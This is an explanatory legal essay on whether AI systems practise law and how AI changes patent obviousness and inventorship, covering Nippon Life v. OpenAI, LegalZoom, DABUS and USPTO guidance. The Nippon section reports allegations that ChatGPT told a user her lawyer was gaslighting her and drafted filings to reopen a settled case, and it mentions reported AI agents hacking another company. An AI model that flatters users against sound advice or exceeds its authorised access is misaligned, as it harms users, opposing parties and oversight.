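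In North Carolina, LegalZoom sued the State Bar after the Bar sent it cease-and-desist letters. *Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against LegalZoom* (2019) covers the dispute. The two sides settled in 2015 through a consent judgment, which Lexplug's *legalzoom.com, Inc. v. N.C. State Bar* describes as a temporary compromise that left the permanent rule to the legislature.

In 2016, North Carolina's legislature established that a website that generates legal documents from a customer's answers is not practising law if it meets certain conditions (General Statutes, section 84-2.2). A North Carolina lawyer must have reviewed every blank template, including each part that might appear in a finished document. The company must tell customers that the forms don't replace a lawyer's advice, and it may not disclaim liability or limit the damages they can recover.

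This law is better than the Texas one. Its ban on disclaimers addresses the Texas opponents' objection, because an injured customer can sue the company. The template condition is an unusual review test, since the lawyer never needs to see any customer's document. It works for a questionnaire, which has a finite stock of clauses, but a chatbot writes new text for each customer, so no lawyer could approve all of it in advance.

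### What Nippon Life alleges against OpenAI

On 4 March 2026 the US insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in federal court in Chicago (Nippon Life, 2026). Graciela Dela Torre had claimed disability benefits under a policy Nippon had sold to her employer. She sued when the payments stopped, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up all her claims and agreeing to end the lawsuit for good.

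A year later Dela Torre asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he replied that it could not be done. Nippon alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers, and ChatGPT drafted a motion to reopen the case.

In February 2025 the judge denied the motion, holding that Dela Torre merely had "second thoughts" about a valid agreement, so the settlement stayed in force. But she kept filing papers, in the old case and in a new lawsuit to which she added Nippon. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) puts the total at over 60 filings, while the lists in the complaint come to 87, not counting the motion to reopen. One filing cited a federal decision that doesn't exist. Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 a filing, and Dela Torre presumably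 spent far less on each one.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract by inducing Dela Torre to break it, of helping her abuse the court process out of revenge, and of practising law without a licence. It wants its $300,000 back, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

The licensing claim rests on the Illinois Attorney Act, under which "no person" may practise law without a licence from the state's supreme court. Another Illinois statute, the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish calls this act the obvious fit for a company whose chatbot allegedly gives legal advice, but Nippon didn't plead it. The judge might reject the licensing claim because it relies on the wrong statute, without deciding whether a chatbot's maker can practise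 law.

### OpenAI's tool argument

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and neither has nor uses any legal skill. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid" and says that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so. Users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

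Nippon replied that a maker is responsible for its tool, as under ordinary product liability law. It argues that the way OpenAI trained ChatGPT showed that the company intended to interfere with the settlement, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. Nippon also cited OpenAI's report that its AI agents had hacked into another company. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which sounds different from a program that only predicts the next word.

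Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal usefulness while denying that ChatGPT can give legal advice. This is a little unfair, because a form book is also useful and has no intentions. OpenAI's argument is fairly strong against the interference claim, for which Nippon must prove that OpenAI knew of the settlement and meant to induce a breach. A chat stored on a company's servers is weak evidence that anyone there knew what it said. By Nippon's own dates, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer on 3 January 2025 about reopening the case, four days before she began asking ChatGPT for legal help.

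The argument is much weaker against the licensing claim. The parts of the Attorney Act that Nippon quotes do not require intent. In *Reynoso*, Frankfort also argued that it had only supplied a tool, and it lost, even though the Ziinet engine, like ChatGPT, was not a person. OpenAI has better ways to distinguish that case. It sells a general-purpose product, not a bankruptcy service, and nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule for reopening settlements, whereas LegalZoom's staff must have written rules for Missouri wills.

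The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on 9 October 2026, and no ruling on OpenAI's motion seems to have been reported by early December.

### Can both lines of cases be right?

Nippon mentions in its complaint that ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which many states use to license lawyers, presumably to help show that ChatGPT does lawyers' work. Under a capability test, the score would help OpenAI, because the more legal work a chatbot can do, the less of it counts as law practice. Under *Reynoso*, a more capable program only gives its customers more of what a licensed lawyer is supposed to provide. These can't both be general rules, but neither court binds the other, and they were applying different states' laws.

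Supervision might reconcile them, since Lola worked under Skadden's lawyers and Reynoso had no lawyer at all. Perhaps routine work stops being law practice when a lawyer answers for it. But Judge Sullivan said in *Lola* that supervision doesn't change what the work is. Supervision can also be nominal. In an Indiana case described by Spahn, a company's sales staff sold 1,306 estate plans, earning $750 to $900 on each of the most expensive packages. They passed each buyer to a lawyer, who received a flat $225 for the documents and any advice. Only nine buyers switched to a cheaper plan after talking to the lawyer, and the court was not persuaded that the lawyers were independent.

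Individual tailoring fits the software cases better. Quicken Family Lawyer, the Ziinet engine and LegalZoom's questionnaire all tailored legal documents to a customer's facts. If Nippon's account is right, so did ChatGPT, which had Dela Torre's description of the settlement and her lawyer's letter. Tailoring also makes errors more dangerous, because a customer has less reason to doubt an answer that seems to take everything into account.

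But nearly all useful software tailors something to the customer. Even an online form that skips questions about children for a customer who has none applies a little law to the facts. A court would have to decide how much tailoring is too much. Choosing an exemption seems a sensible place to draw the line, because the customer's property may depend on the choice and the customer may not know there was one.

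A company's claims about itself are a poorer guide. Such claims counted against both Parsons and Frankfort, and a suitable disclaimer is enough under the Texas exemption. But companies can change their wording without changing their service. Nippon Life says that OpenAI amended its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit tailored legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) found that the update mostly changed the wording and that ChatGPT would still draft a contract on request. The Illinois statute also covers people who practise law *or* hold themselves out as providing legal services, so it applies to anyone who practises law, however they describe their service.

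None of these features makes the *Lola* remark correct as a general rule. But *Lola* largely stops conflicting with *Reynoso* if it is read more narrowly, treating the fact that a machine could do the work only as evidence of how little judgment a worker used. *Reynoso* can still be right on that reading, because a debtor whose program picks an exemption has received a legal decision about his own property, even if no human thought about it.

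### England's authorised AI firm

English law avoids part of this problem because it reserves fewer tasks. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only six kinds of legal activity require authorisation, including conducting litigation and appearing in court. General legal advice isn't one of them, so a company doesn't break the licensing rules merely because its chatbot tells people about their rights.

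In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most English law firms, authorised Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces, and the firm must carry professional insurance. At the time of authorisation, the client had to approve each step, and the system did not suggest case law because it might invent some. In June 2026 Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* reported a court victory for the firm. The victory shows that a firm built around AI can take a dispute through an English court, but one win is little evidence of how often the firm's documents are right.

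The regulator used a status test, so it didn't have to decide whether software can practise law. An authorised firm and named solicitors must be responsible for the work, and their responsibility will stay the same however good the software becomes. The drawback is that anyone who wants to offer the service must first become a solicitor or hire one.

### Chatbot bills and people without lawyers

In March 2026, New York legislators were advancing a blunter rule, a bill that would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. A synopsis in Capitol Fax's *Illinois court case against ChatGPT highlights problems with AI offering professional services* (2026), apparently of the same bill, describes a broader ban. A chatbot could not give any substantive response, information or advice that would be unauthorized practice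 "if taken by a natural person". Users could sue for damages and lawyers' fees, and the company could not use as a defence that it had told them they were talking to a machine.

The drafting reverses the reasoning in *Lola*, where the judges imagined a machine doing a person's work. If a chatbot advised a tenant, a court applying this bill would ask whether a person giving the same advice would be practising law. If the court also accepted the view in *Lola* that work a machine could do is never law practice, the answer would be no, because the chatbot had already done the work. The bill would then prohibit nothing. A legislature that wants such a rule to work should state that a machine's ability to do the task is irrelevant.

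Moxley (2015) argues in *Zooming Past the Monopoly* that lawyers' exclusive rights often put reducing possible risks to clients ahead of competition and innovation, and ultimately harm consumers. People who can't afford a lawyer are choosing between a chatbot and whatever they can work out alone. Many already use AI. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people representing themselves, which is evidence of demand but doesn't show that the results were good.

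Dela Torre had a lawyer who gave her the right answer, so her experience isn't typical of the access problem. If Nippon's account is correct, the chatbot talked her out of good advice. But a ban on tailored answers would also affect a tenant who has no lawyer and wants to know whether a landlord has given enough notice, a question a chatbot may well answer correctly.

As a compromise, a state could let companies offer tailored legal help and, like North Carolina, forbid them to disclaim liability for it, but not require a lawyer to approve every template. Customers would keep the service and could sue when it went wrong, and companies would have a reason to make their chatbots decline the questions they answer badly. This wouldn't compensate an opponent like Nippon, whose costs came from advice given to somebody else, but judges can already restrict people who keep filing baseless motions,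 whether or not a chatbot wrote them.

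## Patent obviousness: what an ordinary worker with AI could find

Patent law has used something close to a capability test since long before *Lola*. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until twenty years after the application. To qualify, the invention must be new and must also go beyond what an ordinary worker in the field would have found obvious, a requirement that US law calls nonobviousness and European law calls inventive step. A company may sell an obvious product, but it can't get a patent to stop others from copying it.

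The ordinary worker is an imaginary figure whom patent lawyers call the skilled person or, in America, often PHOSITA, for "person having ordinary skill in the art". Romm (2021), in *Putting the Person in PHOSITA*, compares this figure to the reasonable person, against whose conduct courts judge carelessness. For most of its history, the obviousness test concerned human ability. But a skilled person with AI can find more, so better AI could make patents harder to get, much as it would shrink the practice of law under the *Lola* remark.

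### From the skilful mechanic to ordinary creativity

In *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), the US Supreme Court considered a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain. Clay knobs and the method of fixing a knob to its metal shank both already existed, and the patentees had combined them. The Court called this the work of "the skilful mechanic, not that of the inventor", and held the patent invalid because the combination took no more ingenuity than an ordinary mechanic in the business possessed.

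Ninety years later the Court seemed to demand much more. *Cuno Engineering v. Automatic Devices* (1941) concerned a car's cigar lighter with a thermostat that switched it off once it was hot. Thermostats already controlled other heating devices. Justice Douglas wrote that a new device, however useful, must reveal "the flash of creative genius". Taken literally, this made the inventor's mental process part of the test, so someone who reached a remarkable result through years of trial and error would have failed.

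In the Patent Act of 1952, Congress rejected the idea that an invention's patentability depends on the way the inventor made it. Under Section 103, the test is whether the invention would have been obvious to a skilled person. According to the official notes, it doesn't matter whether the invention came from long toil or a flash of genius. For the same reason, an invention doesn't become obvious merely because its inventor used AI, although a separate rule requires that a human conceived it.

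The Supreme Court first interpreted section 103 in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), a case about a plough that could flex when it hit a stone. The Court confirmed that Congress had meant to abolish the "flash" test and set out the steps that examiners and judges still follow.

In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court credited the skilled person with more creativity. Teleflex's patent covered an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor attached at a fixed point. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, had looked for a fairly specific reason in earlier documents to combine the pedal and the sensor. The Supreme Court found this too rigid. It described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can fit known pieces together like a puzzle. The Court used a machine as its example of something with no creativity, which was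 natural in 2007.

### How an examiner applies the test

Under *Graham*, the examiner or judge goes through four steps:

1. Establish the prior art, meaning the earlier patents, publications and products that count against the invention.
2. Identify the differences between the prior art and the invention as the patent claims it.
3. Determine the level of ordinary skill in the field.
4. Decide whether the whole invention would have been obvious to someone at that level. Evidence from the market can help here, such as commercial success, a long-felt need, or the failure of others to meet it.

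Six factors from a 1983 Federal Circuit case, *Environmental Designs v. Union Oil*, help with the third step. They are the inventor's education, the type of problems in the field, earlier solutions to them, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology, and the education of workers in the field. The inventor's education is an odd factor to include, since the test is supposed to be about an ordinary worker in the field rather than the inventor.

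An examiner usually finds the parts of the invention in several earlier documents. The examiner must then show that the skilled person would have had a motivation to combine them and "a reasonable expectation of success" (Perritt, 2026, *Flash of Inspiration*).

Obviousness depends on what a skilled person would have done, which is a stricter test than what they could have done. In a dispute over a Netlist memory patent, the chipmaker Micron argued that two circuits in an earlier document, Halbert, made the invention obvious. IPWatchdog's *CAFC Affirms PTAB Rulings Upholding Netlist Patent* (2026) reports that the Federal Circuit disagreed. Combining the circuits would have eliminated the faster memory throughput that one of them was meant to provide, so a skilled person had no good reason to combine them. The European Patent Office draws the same distinction and calls it the "could-would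 approach". A machine's ability to produce an invention is therefore not enough to make the invention obvious, because someone also needs a reason to point the machine in that direction.

### Three ways in which AI raises the bar

AI can affect the obviousness test by changing the skilled person's tools. IPWatchdog's *AI and the Level of Ordinary Skill* compares a drug researcher in 2015, who might screen a few thousand compounds over several months, with one in 2025 who uses AI to screen millions in days. If most people in the field use AI this way, it would be strange to imagine a skilled person who doesn't. The article argues that the *Environmental Designs* factors already allow for this, just as they allow for better laboratory equipment.

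The Federal Circuit took a step in this direction in *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), a case about devices that detect irregular heartbeats. Ni (2026) writes in *The Struggling Hypothetical* that the court endorsed the idea of a skilled person with access to machine learning algorithms. But some of AliveCor's patent claims included machine learning as part of the invention. Deciding that a skilled person would have thought of putting an algorithm into a heart monitor only indirectly supports the idea that such a person uses AI to think of inventions.

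AI may also widen the range of prior art that a skilled person could find. US law already presumes that the skilled person knows every relevant document in the field, however obscure. Documents from other fields count only if they are reasonably pertinent to the problem. Suppose a dental journal describes a joint that would solve a furniture maker's hinge problem. No furniture maker would read the journal, but a language model might suggest the joint in reply to a simple question. Perritt adds that AI can easily state a motivation for combining documents. The drawback is that a model can produce a plausible reason for combining almost anything once told what to combine.

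AI may have its largest effect on what is "obvious to try". In *KSR*, the Court said that when a problem has a finite number of identified and predictable solutions, trying them is probably ordinary work. The Federal Circuit had explained the limit in *In re O'Farrell* (1988), saying that it isn't obvious to try each of numerous possibilities when nothing indicates which is likely to succeed. AI can supply that indication, for example by ranking a million candidates and recommending fifty.

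*In re Kubin* (2009) shows how a reliable method can make its results obvious. The inventors had isolated the gene for a known protein. The Federal Circuit found the gene obvious, even though nobody had previously written down its sequence, because scientists already had standard techniques for getting from such a protein to its gene. The court refused to "discount the significant abilities of artisans of ordinary skill". A court could apply similar reasoning to AI once the methods are reliable enough.

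### One protein, two filing dates

Suppose a company designs a small protein that attaches to a receptor on immune cells and might calm inflammation. Scientists had published the receptor's structure and its role in inflammation before 2015. In one case the company files its patent application in June 2015, and in the other it files for the same protein on 1 December 2026, with nothing like it published in between.

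| Question | June 2015 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a reason to look for such a protein? | Yes | Yes |
| What would an ordinary specialist use? | Laboratory screening and older design software | Freely available AI models, then laboratory tests |
| How long would the search take? | Months or years | Days of computing and some weeks of testing |
| Could the specialist expect to find some protein that binds? | Not with much confidence | Probably |
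| Is the company's protein obvious? | Probably not | Arguable |

The fourth row accounts for most of the change. It was always obvious to want a protein that binds to the receptor, but in 2015 an ordinary specialist had little assurance of getting one.

For applications under current US law, the examiner judges obviousness as of the filing date. Romm notes that patents under the older rules are judged as of the date of invention. Patent law thus settles when to judge what machines can do, a question *Lola* left open. The 2015 patent doesn't become invalid just because AI later makes the search easy. It can last until 2035, and until then the company can sue a rival who independently finds the same protein with AI in an afternoon. The shrinking of the reserved area therefore affects only new applicants.

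Deciding which AI tools the skilled person would use is harder. The skilled person uses ordinary tools, and a tool can be available without being ordinary. In 2026 Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, released a set of protein models to researchers everywhere, having used them to complete a computational search for binding proteins in days. Free access is good evidence that a tool will become ordinary, but a court would still want to know how many specialists had started using it by the filing date.

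### What success rate makes a result expected?

On 24 November 2026, a week before the hypothetical December filing, OpenAI published real figures for this kind of work. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design proteins using reasoning and code. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed small proteins for five targets, and a laboratory tested 322 of them and detected binding in 35 (10.9%), including at least one for every target. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test, so the result doesn't reflect GPT-6.2's ability alone.

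At first sight, 11% suggests that success was unexpected, since any given design would probably fail. But researchers don't stop after one design. If each has the same independent chance p of binding, the chance that at least one of n designs binds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

OpenAI's 322 designs come to about 64 per target. The table shows the result for that many designs per target and for some smaller numbers, with a less successful method for comparison.

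| Designs tested | 1% success rate | 10.9% success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 68% |
| 20 | 18% | 90% |
| 64 | 47% | 99.9% |

At OpenAI's average success rate of 10.9% per design, a laboratory that can afford to test 20 designs has a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. The real chance for a difficult target would be lower, because 10.9% is an average and designs for the same target may all fail for the same reason. Still, the chance that an ordinary project succeeds on an ordinary budget is a better measure of the expectation of success than the chance for a single design, because it matches how specialists decide whether to begin.

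OpenAI's figure is also not the best one for setting the level of skill. 凤凰网 gives 19% as the figure from the original paper on RFdiffusion, an earlier specialist model. *Latent-X* (2025) reports 10–64% for small binding proteins, and Biohub reports 36–88%. The tests used different targets, so their results can't be ranked precisely. But a specialist in December 2026 would have had several good tools, and the skilled person doesn't have to use the newest.

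Success also depends on the starting point. In OpenAI's second round, the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, and the redesigned antibodies bound in 70% of cases for one group and 66% for another. A company that files a patent on a slightly altered version of a known antibody will therefore find it harder to show that its invention wasn't obvious than a company that designs one from scratch.

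The law sets no percentage at which success becomes expected. It doesn't require certainty, but the Federal Circuit has said that hope isn't enough. In *OSI Pharmaceuticals v. Apotex* (2019), the court upheld claims to treating a type of lung cancer with the drug erlotinib, partly because more than 99.5% of drugs for the disease had failed after entering mid-stage trials. Getting a protein to bind to a receptor in a dish is much easier than treating a patient, so in December 2026 a claim to a protein that binds might have been obvious while a claim to curing the disease with it was not.

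It also matters whether the examiner must expect this particular protein or just some protein that binds. A chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 possibilities at each position, can have about 10^130 sequences, so two laboratories with the same software would almost certainly produce different ones. In *Kubin*, by contrast, the standard techniques led to a gene that already existed in nature, so every competent laboratory would have reached roughly the same result.

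The company's best argument is therefore that nobody would have found its exact protein. The counterargument is that a random choice among many equally good answers isn't inventive. This is stronger when the proteins all do the same thing, but then a patent on only one does little harm, since rivals can use another. The company would have a much better case if its protein had an unexpected advantage, such as surviving in the stomach.

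### Should the skilled person become a machine?

In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), the law professor Ryan Abbott (not the sociologist Andrew Abbott) argues that once inventive machines are standard in research, the skilled person should be defined as someone using one, or simply as the machine. As the machines improve, more inventions will be obvious to them, until eventually none qualify for a patent. He accepts that this would end patents, at least in their present form.

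The argument is strongest in a field where everyone has the same machine. If one company gets a better battery coating by asking the machine on Monday, and a competitor would have asked on Tuesday, a patent would make the public pay higher prices for twenty years to get the coating a day earlier. Written Description's *ryan abbott on machines as ip* (2017) summarises the concern that, if people are less skilled than machines, a human standard will let through too many patents on what machines invent.

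But the benchmark may matter less often than Ryan Abbott supposes. In a reply on the same blog, Written Description (2018) agrees that the standard should respond as computers make inventing cheaper, but notes that few cases seem to depend on how skilled the imaginary person is. Parties more often argue about what an earlier document contains or whether anyone had a reason to combine two such documents. Replacing the skilled person with a machine wouldn't settle those arguments, because a machine has no reasons of its own for choosing a project.

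Romm would keep the skilled person human and treat AI like any other tool, so whether the skilled person uses it would depend on whether people in the field commonly do. Romm opposes making applicants disclose their use of AI, partly because examiners might then set the bar too high for inventions made with its help. This fits the 1952 Act well. Two people who file the same invention should get the same answer, even if only one of them used AI.

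Romm's approach disadvantages inventors who can't afford the usual tools. Peter Kramer, a reader who commented on IPWatchdog's article, objected that anything an unassisted independent inventor finds would then be obvious. That is true, but inventors without microscopes faced the same problem, and the patent system doesn't normally reward people for working without equipment.

A more serious weakness is that the approach favours companies with private AI. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's latest internal model met a computer benchmark's requirements for protein design in 43.7% of cases, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. The released GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Someone using the internal model might find proteins that ordinary tools would miss, and could patent them as nonobvious. One proposal that Ni reviews, a "Person Having the Best Available Model in the Art", would address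 this problem if "available" covered models that outsiders can't use. But it would then be unfair to everyone else, who would have their inventions compared with the output of a model they had never seen.

Kahwaji (2025), in *Safeguarding a Human-centric Patent System*, rejects the machine standard on broader grounds. She sees a patent as a bargain between inventors and society, and argues that more technology doesn't automatically mean more progress. She considers replacing the skilled person with a machine a disproportionate response to better research tools. But she also favours a strict standard under which only significant inventions earn patents, so the standard can be demanding even if the skilled person remains human.

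Romm's position seems the best of these for ordinary cases. It needs no new legislation, and it is easier to gather evidence of what people in a field use than of what an idealised machine would invent. As AI improves, Romm's position may lead to nearly the same results as Ryan Abbott's proposal, because a person who usually asks the machine can find whatever the machine can. Keeping the skilled person human would still affect the result where the inventor has noticed a problem that nobody else thought to ask about.

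### Perritt's flash of insight

Perritt agrees that a skilled person with AI could make most inventions obvious, but expects inventions that began with a flash of insight to be an exception. He contrasts Thomas Edison, who had teams of engineers test one possibility after another, with Nikola Tesla, who is supposed to have thought of his electric motor in a sudden flash. AI is good at Edison's method, but Perritt argues that it can't have insights that go beyond the patterns in its training data, so an invention that began with one would remain nonobvious even to a machine. He advises patent lawyers to identify the part of an invention that came from the flash and write the claims around it.

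This resembles the test from *Cuno* that Congress abolished. Perritt has an answer, since he treats the flash as a sign that no systematic search would have predicted the result, and unpredictability does count under section 103. But in that case only the unpredictability matters, and evidence of a flash doesn't help applicants, whether or not they can prove the result was unpredictable.

The claim that AI cannot have such insights is also doubtful. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model first proposed how a new protein might interact with its target, then wrote code to explore shapes that would support this interaction. The first step could plausibly count as an insight if a human had done it. If a machine produces a useful idea that no specialist expected, the skilled person with the same machine can obtain that idea too, whether or not the process is called insight.

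Perritt's distinction would particularly harm medicine, because drug companies do a great deal of methodical testing, which is among the most expensive kinds of research.

### Ni's alternative for drugs

Ni starts from the cost of developing a drug, which estimates put at between $314 million and $4.46 billion. According to an industry association, only 12% of drugs that enter human trials win US approval. AI can make the molecule easier to find without making the trials much cheaper. If the molecule is then unpatentable, a company may not pay for the trials, because competitors could copy the drug afterwards. Quinn (2026), in *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, likewise warns that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery while helping to produce new medicines.

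Ni sorts the existing proposals into those that keep the present test, those that change the "person" or the "skill", and those that rely on other evidence, such as whether the AI can generate the claimed invention again. Ni finds problems with all of them. For example, AI models are opaque and their results are hard to reproduce, so nobody can easily say what an average model would have found. Ni suggests that, in the short term, applicants rely on newly discovered biological targets or on unexpected improvements in a drug's other properties, though better AI could eventually predict those too.

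In the long term, Ni would replace nonobviousness with "inventive commercial viability", which combines technical inventiveness with the prospect of a usable product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves US medicines, would assess the technical side of AI-made drugs, and the patent office would make the final decision.

The proposal would reward the part of the work that remains expensive, but its main difficulty is timing. By Ni's own account, companies usually apply to patent a compound before they start preclinical research, when the FDA would have little to assess. Waiting for better data would leave the compound unprotected. US law already protects newly approved drugs from copying, whether or not they are patented, generally for five years for chemical drugs and twelve for biological ones. Extending that protection might be a simpler remedy. Examiners could then apply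 the ordinary obviousness test without worrying that refusing a patent would stop the trials.

### What the patent offices have done

In April 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) asked the public how AI affects prior art and the skilled person. Its questions included how the level of skill changes as AI becomes more common, and it referred to the *Environmental Designs* factors. It held a public listening session that July.

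The answers varied. According to IPWatchdog, the European Patent Office hinted that the skilled person's knowledge and use of AI might affect the level of skill. Kahwaji also submitted a comment, and her later article defends a human standard. The USPTO had issued no guidelines on the question by the start of 2025, and it isn't clear that it has adopted any since.

In January 2026, a judge at the European Patent Office went a little further, saying that AI is forcing a reassessment of the skilled person and that the obviousness threshold may have to change as the technology spreads (Clarke-Williams, 2026, *European Patent Office judge says AI could force change in obviousness threshold*). The remarks are not binding, and the one about the threshold is tentative, but they suggest that the office would be open to the argument if a company challenging a patent brought good evidence that AI was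 routine in the field.

### Asking today's model about an earlier date

An examiner could ask an AI whether an invention is obvious, to try to avoid the argument about what a skilled person with AI would find. Perritt considers current models nearly as good as examiners at analysing obviousness, and his appendices include an assessment by Anthropic's Claude of William Shockley's ideas for the transistor from the 1940s. Claude learned from text by people who had known about transistors for decades, so its opinion is poor evidence of what an engineer would have thought at the time.

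Human experts are also prone to hindsight, and both *Graham* and *KSR* warn against it. Hindsight is harder to detect in a model. Its training data may include the patent, the products based on it, and textbooks that present the invention as the natural next step. Telling the model to ignore everything after 2015 doesn't remove what it has learned. And an examiner who pastes in the patent claim and asks whether it was obvious has already told the model what the invention is.

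A fairer experiment would use a model whose training data stopped before the filing date and give it only the problem. The examiner could run it a thousand times and count how often it proposed the claimed solution. Finding it in 400 runs would be strong evidence of obviousness, but if only three runs found it, the examiner would have to ask whether a specialist would have picked those three answers from the thousand. To be fair to applicants, the examiner should also count a failure to find the solution in their favour, as another reader of IPWatchdog's article suggested.

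Even this wouldn't work well for judging what was obvious in 2015. Someone could train a modern model only on text from before that year, but no specialist in 2015 had such a model. The experiment would show what a 2026 machine could do with 2015 knowledge, while the legal test is what an ordinary worker could have done in 2015 with the tools available then.

For the December 2026 application, an archived copy of a tool that specialists were using at the time would be much better evidence. But somebody would have to keep the copy working, because the patent could last until 2046 and a court might not need it until long after the developer withdrew the model.

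## Patent inventorship: conception in a human mind

Even an invention that isn't obvious can't be patented without an inventor. US law has two requirements for inventors, which people often treat as one. An inventor must be a natural person (a status test) and must have conceived the invention (an origin test), which roughly means forming the complete idea in their own mind. Someone who copies a design from a chatbot's answer is a natural person but may not have conceived the design. Neither requirement depends on what a machine could have done, though that may affect whether the invention is obvious.

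### The DABUS applications

In July 2019 Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, applied for US patents on a light that flashes to attract attention in an emergency and on a food container with fractal walls. He named his program DABUS as the sole inventor of both. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes DABUS as a set of neural networks in which one generates variations on its training data and another rates them for novelty and usefulness. Thaler said he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention. He submitted the inventor's sworn statement on DABUS's behalf and a document transferring DABUS's rights to himself.

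The USPTO refused the applications, and the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), in an opinion by Judge Stark. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. It refers to this individual as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires inventors to declare that they believe they are the original inventor. Thaler's lawyer was Ryan Abbott, the professor who has proposed letting machines set the standard for obviousness. Thaler argued that excluding AI inventors made patentability depend on how the invention was made, contrary to the 1952 Act. Stark replied that the provision Thaler cited isn't about inventorship and doesn't override the definition of an inventor.

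The USPTO had not disputed Thaler's account of what DABUS did, so the court assumed it was true. The decision therefore isn't evidence that a machine conceived anything. Stark also did not decide whether people who invent with the help of AI can get patents.

The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023, under a statute that defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. It added that the outcome might have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and DABUS was his tool. The European Patent Office rejected the applications in 2019, and its appeal board agreed in 2021 because an inventor must have legal capacity. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS, but its patent office checks only that the forms are complete.

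Thaler did better in Germany by naming himself as the inventor. In 2024 the Federal Court of Justice accepted his form, which added that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, report that the court required a human contribution that significantly influenced the result, but did not specify how large it must be or of what kind. They cite a critic who thinks the ruling makes naming an inventor a legal fiction. The criticism seems fair, since Thaler had told the American authorities that he took no part in the conception. Germany kept the status test but made the origin test very easy to pass.

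### What conception requires

The leading American case on conception concerns AZT, an early AIDS drug. In late 1984, scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome found that AZT worked against two mouse viruses. By 6 February 1985 they had drafted a patent application that covered using AZT to treat people with HIV and specified the doses, although nobody had tested the drug on HIV. They had just sent a sample, labelled only "Compound S", to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About two weeks later, NIH scientists reported that it worked against live HIV in human cells.

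In *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (Federal Circuit, 1994), two makers of generic drugs argued that the NIH scientists were joint inventors, because Burroughs Wellcome could only hope the drug would work until the test succeeded. Judge Mayer rejected this argument for five of the six patents and held that the trial judge had decided the sixth too early. Conception is the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor must have a particular solution, not just a goal or a research plan, and it must be clear enough that someone of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. But the inventor doesn't have to know that the invention will work, which is established at a later stage called reduction to practice.

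To conceive a chemical, an inventor must know its structure and a way to make it. Mayer cited two earlier cases in which scientists had a plan for finding a gene but did not conceive the gene until they knew its sequence. Inventors also need evidence of conception besides their own word. A dated draft can serve as that evidence, but Mayer said conception itself "occurs in the inventors' minds, not on paper".

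When several people work together, no single one needs to have had the whole idea. *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998) set three conditions that each joint inventor must meet:

1. Contribute significantly to the conception or the reduction to practice.
2. Make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention.
3. Do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

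### From joint inventor to laboratory equipment

In February 2024, the USPTO applied these factors to people working with AI, even to someone working alone. As Shchetynin and colleagues explain, at least one person had to contribute significantly to each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent covers). A person didn't qualify merely by presenting the AI with a problem, recognising that its answer was good, or owning or overseeing the system. But a person could qualify by writing a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution, or by developing an essential building block of the invention. The USPTO admitted there was no "bright-line test".

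In November 2025, the agency withdrew all of this. According to the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the *Pannu* factors apply only between natural persons. An AI system can't be a joint inventor, so joint inventorship isn't at issue when a person works alone with AI. Examiners should treat AI like laboratory equipment, software or a research database, and ask only whether the person conceived the invention in the ordinary sense.

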